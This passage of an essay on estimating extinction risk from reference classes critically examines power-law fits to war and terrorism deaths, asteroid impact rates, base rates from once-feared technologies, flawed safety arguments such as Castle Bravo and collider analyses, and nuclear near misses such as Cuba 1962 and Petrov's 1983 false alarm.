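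Clare doubts that the wars are comparable for the opposite reason. About a third of the dataset predates 1900, when a war across several continents with bombers and machine guns was impossible, and he thinks weapons have since changed the range of possible outcomes again. Vasco Grilo, who disputes Clare's estimate in *Can a war cause human extinction*, replies that war deaths as a share of world population show no clear trend over the past 600 years. He suggests that better weapons tend to bring better defences and stronger deterrence. That may be true of the average war, but the average is a poor guide to the largest wars, which are the ones that matter here.

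### The same wars, a different curve

Clare and Martin found only two papers that had tested alternatives to a power law on the war data, and in both, other curves also fitted well. One of the papers, by Clauset and two co-authors in 2009, compared the power law with four alternatives and found no reason to prefer it.

Grilo's estimate of the risk of extinction from war depended heavily on the type of curve he fitted. He used yearly combat deaths as a share of world population and fitted curves to the worst years. A power law gave a 0.0122% chance of extinction per year, almost exactly Clare's figure. A generalised Pareto distribution, which can have a maximum size, fitted slightly better and gave a chance of exactly zero. It also has theoretical support, because extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, implies that the upper tails of many distributions approach this form. Grilo then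 fitted all 111 types of distribution in a standard software library and took the median of their results, about one in 16 trillion per year.

Clare conceded that his estimate had been too high, but thought this one far too low. With more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in existence and several wars under way, he found it hard to believe that a war would cause human extinction only once in trillions of years. He also objected that it would take absurdly strong evidence to overcome such a small starting probability. Grilo answered that the figure was not his best guess and that he had not meant it as a starting point for formal updating, though he saw some merit in using it that way.

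Clare favoured some kind of average over the median. Grilo replied that a single curve can dominate a simple average. If 33 curves give practically nothing, adding one that gives 0.0219% a year raises the average to about one in 155,000 a year.

Clare's argument seems stronger. Grilo's median depends on which curves a software library happens to include, and nobody chose those curves as a sample of plausible theories of war. Anyone who gives the power law even a 1 in 100 chance of holding all the way to extinction should put the risk at at least about 0.012% per century, which is a hundredth of Clare's estimate but vastly more than Grilo's median.

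### Terrorism and biological attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied the method to biological weapons. For terrorism with biological or chemical weapons they took $k$ as 0.5 from earlier research. If the curve starts at one death, the share of attacks that kill more than five billion people is

$$(5\times10^9)^{-0.5}\approx 0.000014.$$

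They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, which gives 1.4 in a million per year. For biological warfare they used a $k$ of 0.41 and assumed a new war every two years. They also assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of wars on that scale and that a tenth of those would end in extinction, which gives 0.5 in a million per year.

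Both calculations start the curve at one death, and their results are sensitive to that choice. Lists of wars usually include only those with at least 1,000 deaths, and starting the war curve there would raise the result 17-fold. The terrorism calculation errs in the other direction, because it assumes that the yearly attack kills someone. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 caused any deaths.

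They call the method naive and its results order-of-magnitude guesses. They also consider the results conservative, because a curve fitted to past attacks leaves out their main worry, that biotechnology will make far deadlier weapons available to many more people.

A wider class of attacks gives a much lower figure. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a power law fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist incidents of all kinds and extended it to the whole human population, which gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rate for biological and chemical terrorism alone implies about 70 in a million over the same period, more than 20,000 times as much. These estimates cannot both be right, because the risk from all terrorism includes the risk from biological and chemical terrorism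 and so must be at least as high.

The blogger made the calculation to show why nobody should trust it. The data cover three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the calculation extends the line over seven more to reach extinction. A slight downward bend in the line would cut the estimate a thousandfold or more. Even within the data, the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period.

### Whether the curve bends before the end

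A power law for deaths cannot hold beyond the size of the population. Grilo points out that, under a power law, a disaster that kills at least 800 million people is exactly as likely to kill at least eight billion as one that kills at least eight billion is to kill at least 80 billion, which is more people than exist. The population sets the upper limit, but the estimated chance of a disaster killing everyone depends on whether the curve starts to fall faster below that limit. There are no data on this for disasters larger than the worst on record.

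Two political scientists, Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky, have argued that wars become harder to continue as they grow, because the public presses harder for peace as more of the population is drawn in, and the fighting becomes too complicated to manage. Clare and Martin are not fully convinced. They accept that nineteenth-century armies could not have killed everyone however long they fought, but see no such technological limit on a war with nuclear or biological weapons.

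*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how wars grow. It compares battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Each further year of fighting carried about a 10% risk that the yearly toll would double and a 1% risk that it would rise at least tenfold. Civil wars tended to subside once they passed about 500 deaths a year, which helps to explain why very large ones are rare. Wars between states seemed as likely to escalate as to subside, however large they had become.

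This is weak evidence against an early bend. The finding about wars between states rests on 97 year-to-year changes in 18 conflicts, none of which came close to a billion deaths. Clauset and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the civil wars, that a single country has a limited number of people to fight and die. If that is the reason, a war large enough to exhaust the world's population should eventually subside too.

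Killing the last survivors may also require more than a continuation of what killed everyone else. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, objected to Clare's estimate, arguing that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead. A disease would have to reach isolated communities and kill people with rare genetic resistance. Millett and Snyder-Beattie allow for this by stopping their curve at five billion deaths and adding a separate chance of extinction. This approach is sensible, but the 10% chance they use is an assumption that cannot be tested against any death toll.

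Even eight billion deaths would not cause extinction if they were spread over a long war, because people would keep having children. Grilo notes that the world's population grew by about 2% during the First World War and 5% during the Second. But the war datasets count only deaths in battle. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity through famine might add relatively few deaths to such a count, so the battle-death curve could miss the wars that matter most.

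Old death tolls are also uncertain, but the most harmful errors are those that vary with the size of the event. If every toll in the record were twice as high, the exponent would stay the same, and with $k$ at 0.53 the estimated frequency of an eight-billion-death war would rise by only 44%. But if chroniclers exaggerated the greatest massacres and overlooked small ones, the fitted curve would be too flat and the estimate too high.

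### One world or many societies

So far the unit has been the whole world, which has recovered from every catastrophe it has suffered. If we count individual societies instead, near-total destruction has many precedents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the Native American peoples who had no immunity to European diseases and often faced several at once. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%.

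How severe a disaster looks depends on which population its deaths are measured against. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people, although the estimates are very uncertain. It killed about 5% of the combined population of the four countries that fought it.

The chance of a global collapse depends on how far local collapses happen together, as well as on how common they are. Suppose the world has ten regions, each with a 10% chance of collapse in a given century. If they collapse independently, the chance that all ten do so in the same century is one in ten billion. If whatever destroys one destroys them all, it is one in ten. A list of past collapses provides the 10% figure at best, and is little help in judging which of these cases is closer to the truth today. Trade and air travel have probably moved the world towards the second.

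Local collapses differ from a global one in other ways. The epidemics in the Americas came from outside, carried by people who already had some immunity, and no outside population could infect the whole world in that way. But a ruined region can also receive food and settlers from elsewhere, which would be impossible if the whole world were ruined. Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose their examples, all of which left survivors, because they are the most striking, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens.

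A closer parallel to human extinction is a species of rat on Christmas Island that died out after new diseases arrived. The whole species lived on one island, so a regional disaster was also a global one. Humans live on every continent, so the class of regional disasters is a better guide to the collapse of civilisations than to human extinction.

Researchers must also choose whether to count deaths or the share of the population killed. The plague of Justinian in the sixth century killed about 25 million people, half the toll of the 1918 influenza but more than a tenth of humanity at the time. Shares seem more natural for measuring extinction risk. However, Clauset warns that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that people everywhere contribute equally to violence, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Because population has grown so fast, dividing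 by it nearly always makes war appear to decline, even if the wars themselves have not changed.

### Why asteroids are different

The same method works much better for asteroids. The curve describes their diameters, which do not depend on human behaviour, and small asteroids hit the Earth often enough to show the curve's shape. Craters record the larger impacts over hundreds of millions of years. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, at the time of the last mass extinction, was about ten kilometres across, so the estimator does not have to extend the curve beyond the data. The estimator can then calculate the energy of an impact from the asteroid's mass and speed.

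Astronomers can also track individual asteroids rather than rely only on the base rate, much as a doctor can examine John Smith's lungs instead of consulting a table for Englishmen. They have worked out the paths of about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance that one of that size will hit the Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000.

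That is the chance of an impact, not of extinction. As titotal observes, we can't reliably estimate whether humanity could deflect a large asteroid, or how people would cope if it struck. But successful deflection or a good response would only reduce the danger, so the impact rate is still an upper limit on the risk of extinction from a large natural impact. The record of past wars gives no such limit for war, because the people whose response is uncertain also decide how far the war goes.

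## Technologies that were feared as catastrophic

People have feared that an atomic bomb would set fire to the air, that engineered bacteria would spread cancer, and that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth. None of this happened. An optimist can treat such fears as a reference class and argue that many inventions looked capable of destroying humanity but none did, so the next one probably won't either.

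This class has an advantage over fossils and wars because its members, like many of the hazards that worry people today, are new human inventions. But the reasons these inventions didn't cause a catastrophe differ considerably, which weakens the class.

### Why four feared technologies did not end the world

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures like those at the centre of the sun. He worried that the heat might start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* recounts that Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that the air would not ignite, and that the first bomb test in 1945 confirmed this. The reason, according to a 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear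 Weapon*, is that the air would lose energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, however hot it became. If that is right, no number of such tests would have ignited the air.

Recombinant DNA is a less clear case. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and one planned experiment would have put DNA from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend the riskiest work. The following year about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could resume with safeguards, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. No epidemic followed, and authorities later relaxed the rules. This suggests that most experiments were not very dangerous, but nobody knows what would have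 happened without the early safeguards.

The fear that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer was correct. Manufacturers had used CFCs in refrigerators since about 1930, partly because they seemed safe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. A count of inventions feared when new would omit CFCs, because the fear came more than forty years after the invention.

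Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. They also feared that empty space might drop to a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light. The main reply is that natural particles have been striking the Moon and stars for billions of years, often at much higher energies. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls this the cosmic ray argument. If the argument is sound, nearly all the evidence of safety comes from those natural collisions, and very little comes from the colliders' own years of operation without disaster.

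None of these four inventions caused a global catastrophe, but only CFCs were clearly dangerous on a global scale. The disasters feared from the bomb test and the colliders were probably impossible, so those cases are almost no help in estimating how often humanity survives a really dangerous technology.

### Counting the inventions

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff used a much longer list to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. The calculation would be the same for any new technology. He went through an online timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story that ended in something like extinction, whether or not anyone had feared such a disaster at the time.

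He then applied the Jeffreys prior, which after $n$ threatening inventions and no extinctions gives the next one a $1/(2n+2)$ chance of causing extinction.

Freitas-Groff counted the record in three ways. He counted individual inventions, and he grouped them into fairly distinct categories. He also estimated how many past inventions he would have found threatening, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that attract plausible claims of extinction risk. The table shows the numbers of cases that his formula implies for extinction within 50 years of an invention, with Laplace's rule for comparison.

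| What he counted | Cases | Jeffreys prior | Laplace's rule | Rate with a 1% chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual inventions | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Categories of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Inventions, estimated from emerging technologies | 6.9 | 6.3% | 11% | 49% |

The same history gives rates from 0.61% to 6.3%, a tenfold difference that comes only from how he counted. The last column shows that the record rules out little. If each invention had a chance $r$ of causing extinction, the chance of surviving $n$ of them would be $(1-r)^n$, and the column gives the $r$ that makes this 1%. That rate is 5.5% for 81 inventions and 49% for about seven.

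The figures for inventions and categories are roughly consistent for past technologies. Each category contains nine inventions on average, and nine inventions at 0.61% each carry a combined risk of about 5.4%, close to the 5.0% for a category. But the figures can't be used to determine whether the next technology is one more invention or a whole new category, and AI could reasonably be either. The counts of 81 and 6.9 inventions do conflict, because they use different standards for calling an invention threatening.

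Most of the risk in these estimates comes from the prior. If the future brings as many threatening inventions as the past did, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is about 29% under the Jeffreys prior, whether the past is counted as 81 inventions, nine categories or seven inventions. A finer count lowers the estimated risk per item but leaves the total about the same.

The method also ignores how long the danger lasts. Freitas-Groff's lowest estimate of the risk of extinction within ten years of an invention is 0.54%, nearly as high as the 0.61% for fifty years. The formula implies 91 inventions in the ten-year record and 81 in the fifty-year one, presumably because ten of them are less than fifty years old. The fifty-year estimate is therefore higher only because it is based on fewer cases.

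Freitas-Groff thinks the estimates are probably too high and suggests treating them as an upper bound, because the calculation starts from even odds of extinction and leaves out other evidence, such as humanity's long survival. The starting odds are the stronger reason, since past survival is weak evidence about new hazards.

If the record contained a few real catastrophes, the prior would matter less, but researchers would still have to decide which technologies to count. Freitas-Groff also estimated the chance that an invention transforms the world as much as writing or the Industrial Revolution did. Such transformations have happened more than once, but his estimate still varies from 17.8% if he counts only inventions that looked potentially transformative to 1.3% if he counts historic inventions in general.

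### Drawing from an urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" and does not credit wise policy.

His vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball, which will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world adopts far stronger policing and global governance. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, which is a much lower threshold than extinction. He does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

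A long run of safe draws can make the next draw look safe without showing that the whole urn is. Suppose the urn holds $N$ balls and, as in C. D. Broad's version of the rule of succession, every possible mixture was equally likely at the start. After $m$ safe draws, the chance that there are no black balls at all is

$$\frac{m+1}{N+1}.$$

If the urn holds 1,000 possible inventions and the first 81 were safe, the chance that the next one is black is only 1.2%, but the chance that at least one of the remaining 919 is black is 92%. Freitas-Groff's low rate for a single invention is therefore compatible with Bostrom's hypothesis.

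The 92% depends on a prior that made an entirely safe urn very unlikely. Someone who started with even odds that the urn had no black balls, and spread the remaining probability equally over the other mixtures, would be 99% sure after the same 81 safe draws that it had none.

These calculations also assume that future inventions are as likely to be catastrophic as past ones were. That is doubtful, because early inventions could hardly have killed everyone and later ones are more powerful. Bostrom thinks the risk of an accidental disaster is usually negligible but could be significant when a technology creates unprecedented conditions. If only ten of the 81 inventions had created such conditions, the Jeffreys estimate for another invention that did so would be 4.5%, seven times the figure for the whole list. For the first invention of a new kind, the estimate would be the prior's 50%.

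Bostrom uses the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933, to show how a past discovery might have gone worse. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed sooner or later, and he expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would then have destroyed many cities.

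In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that luck is notoriously hard to prove and that an urn is a crude model of invention. Technologies build on one another, so researchers could map their connections and find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He compares them to a mechanic, who knows which parts are likely to fail without knowing every detail of the car.

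If Ćirković is right, an estimator should study what a new technology is built from instead of treating it as a random draw. Teller's colleagues did something like this when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But a study of this kind in 1933 could not have shown how hard a bomb would be to build, because nobody yet knew which materials would sustain a chain reaction. Ćirković acknowledges a similar objection, that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge. A base rate would be most useful for such technologies, but they are also the least like the inventions already on the list.

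Even the claim that there have been no black balls depends on counting humanity as a single civilisation. Bostrom says the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and fight far from home could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Those peoples didn't create the inventions themselves, but he also mentions the theory that Easter Islanders damaged their own society by cutting down their forests.

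### Whether precautions count as successes

CFCs did damage the ozone layer, and governments acted before the damage became far worse. Whether that counts as a safe outcome depends on which probability is being estimated. The case is a success when estimating the chance of catastrophe given that people respond to warnings, but it is evidence of danger when estimating the chance if nobody responds, because CFC production would have continued. This illustrates Hájek's point that a probability is incomplete until its author states the condition.

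The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of the 81 inventions would have caused extinction without precautions, and that precautions worked every time. About 12% of threatening inventions would then need precautions. After ten successes and no failures, the chance that precautions fail next time is 4.5% under the Jeffreys prior. The risk is the product of the two, about 0.6%, which is almost the same as Freitas-Groff's lowest figure. But if the next technology comes without precautions, the risk is 12%, about twenty times as high.

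Precautions are harder to take during a race against an enemy, which the biologists at Asilomar did not face. Bostrom imagines that the wartime calculations had left a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years of study. In that case, the Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

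Bostrom also places the ozone treaty in a different reference class, attempts to solve problems that require global cooperation. That class includes climate change, where progress has been much slower. A new technology that is profitable and hard to replace may resemble fossil fuels more than CFCs. If so, counting the ozone case as an ordinary success would make that technology look too safe. If regulators responded to a low risk estimate by dropping the precautions that had prevented past catastrophes, the risk could rise above the estimate.

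### Safety arguments that turned out to be wrong

The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb relied on a calculation that it would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American nuclear scientists calculated that a test called Castle Bravo would yield about six megatons, with a range of four to eight. It yielded fifteen. They had left out the contribution of one lithium isotope, which supplied more of the energy than the isotope they had included. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom suggests that we were lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

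Castle Bravo belongs to another class that an estimator can use, scientific arguments that turned out to be wrong. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the soundness of the argument, so that the full probability is

$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A).$$

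The last term is the chance that the argument is flawed, $P(\neg A)$, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. If both probabilities are one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

When a report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, a flaw in the report probably means that the risk is higher, because nearly every other possible value is higher. When the estimate is moderate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower, but correcting the estimate then makes little difference.

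Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail. The calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The model can leave out something important, as it did at Castle Bravo. Or the theory can be inadequate. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

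To estimate how common flaws are, they collected error rates from several fields:

| Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.0063% |
| The same, if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | about 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real-world use | about 88% |

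Ord and colleagues conclude that a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. But choosing a figure from this list raises the reference class problem again, because the rates differ by a factor of about 14,000 and none comes from safety reports. Many spreadsheet errors are harmless, and a retracted biology paper is not much like a physics argument that hostile critics have examined. Their historical examples are also famous failures, and they do not count similar arguments that held up.

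A 1999 analysis estimated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous strangelet. The analysis took about thirty steps to reach that figure. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case relied partly on the Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues treat this as a proven flaw in an important safety argument. It is a weaker example than it seems, because the correction did not reveal a higher risk. And if Thomas is right that no such allowance is needed, the omission may not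 have been a flaw.

Ord and colleagues calculate that if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, the chance of it destroying the Earth and its 6.5 billion people would have to be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume a chance that low without a good argument for it.

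A good way to reduce this risk is to find independent arguments for the same conclusion, because all of them would have to fail. The collider's 2008 safety analysis did this for black holes. It argued that they would evaporate almost at once, and that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge. If they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would have produced them too, and any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think the analysis should be the final word.

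They argue that their reasoning does not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so, and they consider not dropping it just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and reported risks should be taken at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would become about one in ten million.

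The hardest term to estimate is $P(X\mid\neg A)$, the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. We have no record of flawed safety arguments that ended in extinction, but Freitas-Groff's rate for threatening inventions could serve as an estimate of this term, since it uses no safety argument. His lowest figure, 0.61%, is four times the 0.15% limit. Combined with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, it implies about 4,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, which therefore fails the test. But his figure comes mostly from a prior that began at even odds of extinction, and the collider would pass if the prior began at much lower odds.

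## Near misses

A near miss is an incident that people judge to have come close to catastrophe. Before July 2000 nobody had died in a Concorde crash, so a count of fatal crashes gave the aircraft a perfect record. But its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a fuel tank. That July, a burst tyre ruptured a tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Martin Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that studying the earlier failures might well have led the airlines to ground the fleet before the crash.

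Hellman and others have applied the same idea to nuclear war. One nuclear war has already happened, in 1945, which would suggest a rate of one in 72 years, as Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, point out. They reject that rate, partly because only one country had nuclear weapons then and could use them without fear of retaliation. The alternative is to start from incidents since 1945 and multiply three factors:

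$$\text{yearly risk}=\text{incidents per year}\times P(\text{escalation}\mid\text{incident})\times P(\text{global catastrophe}\mid\text{escalation}).$$

Only the first factor comes from counting. No incident since 1945 has led to nuclear war, so an estimator has to judge how likely each one was to escalate, and then how likely a nuclear war is to become a global catastrophe.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy first thought he would have to bomb them, and some of his generals also wanted to invade. He chose a naval blockade instead and announced it on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

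On Saturday 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without the permission their orders required. The same day, another U-2 got lost on a flight from Alaska and entered Soviet airspace, where fighters tried to shoot it down. American destroyers also dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to let him fire it. By another account, Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but the submarine was never close to firing.

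After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought the odds were about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, his treasury secretary, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman (2012) collects these judgements in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* and notes that Kennedy did not say what kind of war he meant.

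None of these men knew about the torpedo. Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, a possibility the men had given little thought. Hellman therefore discounts the two optimists. But the Americans were also unaware of some reassuring facts. Soviet leaders considered letting their commander in Cuba use the short-range weapons against a landing, then sent him orders that forbade it. How reassuring that is depends on whether his officers would have obeyed, since the officers who shot down the U-2 had disobeyed orders.

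Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use Kennedy's odds to compare nuclear war with natural hazards. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the lower of his two figures would put the chance of extinction that year at

$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{1000}=\frac{1}{3000}.$$

"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" gives 1 in 14,000 a year as its most conservative bound on the natural extinction rate, so the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times that bound.

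This result depends heavily on whose odds one uses. Bundy's 1% gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, about a seventh of the bound. The result also depends on the year chosen. If a crisis like Cuba happens once in fifty years, Kennedy's lower figure gives an average risk of 1 in 150,000 a year. That is also well below the bound, but nearly four times the highest extinction rate for mammals. The one in a thousand figure is an assumption in every version of the calculation.

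### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket exhaust.

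Petrov could not have started a nuclear war himself, though people often credit him with preventing one. A report of an attack would have led to war only if his superiors had believed it without confirmation from radar and the Soviet leadership had then ordered a strike. The leadership might have been more willing than usual to order one because relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. To estimate the probability of escalation, we would need to know how Petrov's superiors would have responded to a report of an attack, but he never gave them one.

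### Three models

Hellman's 2008 estimate covers only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. He found three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have started such a crisis: the placing of American missiles in Turkey, which he considers the origin of the 1962 crisis; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe.

| Step | Basis | Estimate |
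|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a Cuban crisis | Three in 50 years | 6% a year |
| The event leads to a crisis | One of the three did | 1 in 3 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | Judgement | 10% to 50% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | Judgement | 10% to 50% |
| All four steps | Product | 0.02% to 0.5% a year |

The final range amounts to a 2% to 39% chance over a century. Hellman calls it a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a nuclear war could start, but it is one only if the step probabilities estimated by judgment are not too high. With Bundy's 1% for the third step, the bottom of the range drops to 0.002% a year.

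Hellman's choices both raised and lowered his estimate, though Beard and colleagues accuse him of openly cherry-picking his evidence so as not to appear alarmist. Setting aside Bundy and Dillon raised it. He kept the fourth step, which lowered it, to avoid sounding alarmist, even though he suspects that Kennedy's odds were already for full-scale war. If they were, the fourth step is unnecessary and the risk is 0.2% to 1% a year.

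Hellman's later estimates cover more routes to war and are higher. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* puts the total risk at about 1% a year. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compares the risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and once a year during the war. With a six-chambered revolver, the risk rises from about 1% a year to 17%.

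*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the kind of war that could have started in Petrov's case, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. It describes three stages in the American warning system. When one type of sensor detects a possible missile, officers hold a conference to investigate. If a second type of sensor confirms it, they hold another conference to assess the threat. Only a high-confidence warning leads to a third conference, at which the president decides whether to launch.

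From 1977 to 1983, the Americans held 999 first-stage conferences and six second-stage conferences. No American alarm is publicly known to have reached the president's conference. Barrett and colleagues place the 1983 Soviet alarm at the second stage. They know of only one alarm that reached the third stage, in 1995. Russian operators thought a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leadership considered an immediate nuclear response.

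The remaining factors are harder to estimate. Barrett and colleagues take 2% as the most likely yearly chance of a crisis between the two countries, because they count the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in fifty years. They set the maximum at 6%, which corresponds to three crises in the same period. They estimate the chance that an alarm reaches the leaders, and the chance that the leaders then launch, by applying the reasoning behind Laplace's rule to a record with almost no such events.

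The model's average estimate of the risk of war is 2% a year if a false alarm can lead to war at any time, and 1% if it can do so only during a crisis. The medians are lower, at 0.9% and 0.3%. In the first case, 90% of the model's results fall between 0.02% and 7% a year. Crises account for about half of the risk in that case, although the two countries are in crisis well under 1% of the time in the model.

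Barrett and colleagues check these figures against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when no such war occurred. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only a risk above 8% a year, so the test is very easy to pass.

Baum and colleagues extend the approach to fourteen routes to nuclear war and list 60 incidents, including the Second World War, but give no probability. They think estimating the remaining factors would require too much guesswork, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. They cite Lewis and others, who argued in 2014 that many came quite close, and Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none has since 1945.

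None of the three models estimates the chance that a nuclear war would cause human extinction. If that chance is one in a thousand, Hellman's 2008 range implies an extinction risk of 0.002% to 0.05% per century. If it is one in ten, the range becomes 0.2% to 5%.

### Longer and shorter lists

The number of near misses depends on how researchers define them. Andrew Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, finds twelve occasions on which national leaders seriously contemplated using nuclear weapons and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised use. His first list includes the Cuban missile crisis. It also includes a 1969 border conflict between the Soviet Union and China, because a Soviet official asked how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Bennett defines near misses broadly because, at this stage, he would rather include doubtful cases than miss relevant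 ones.

The effect of a longer list on the estimate depends on how the estimator treats escalation. Suppose there have been $n$ incidents in $T$ years and none led to war. If each has a fixed chance of escalating, the estimated risk rises in proportion to $n$. But if the estimator takes the chance of escalation from the same list, using Laplace's rule, the yearly risk is

$$\frac{n}{T}\times\frac{1}{n+2},$$

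which can never exceed $1/T$, however many incidents the list contains. The table applies both methods to a period of 72 years.

| List | Incidents | Yearly risk if 1% of incidents escalate | Yearly risk with Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba alone | 1 | 0.014% | 0.46% |
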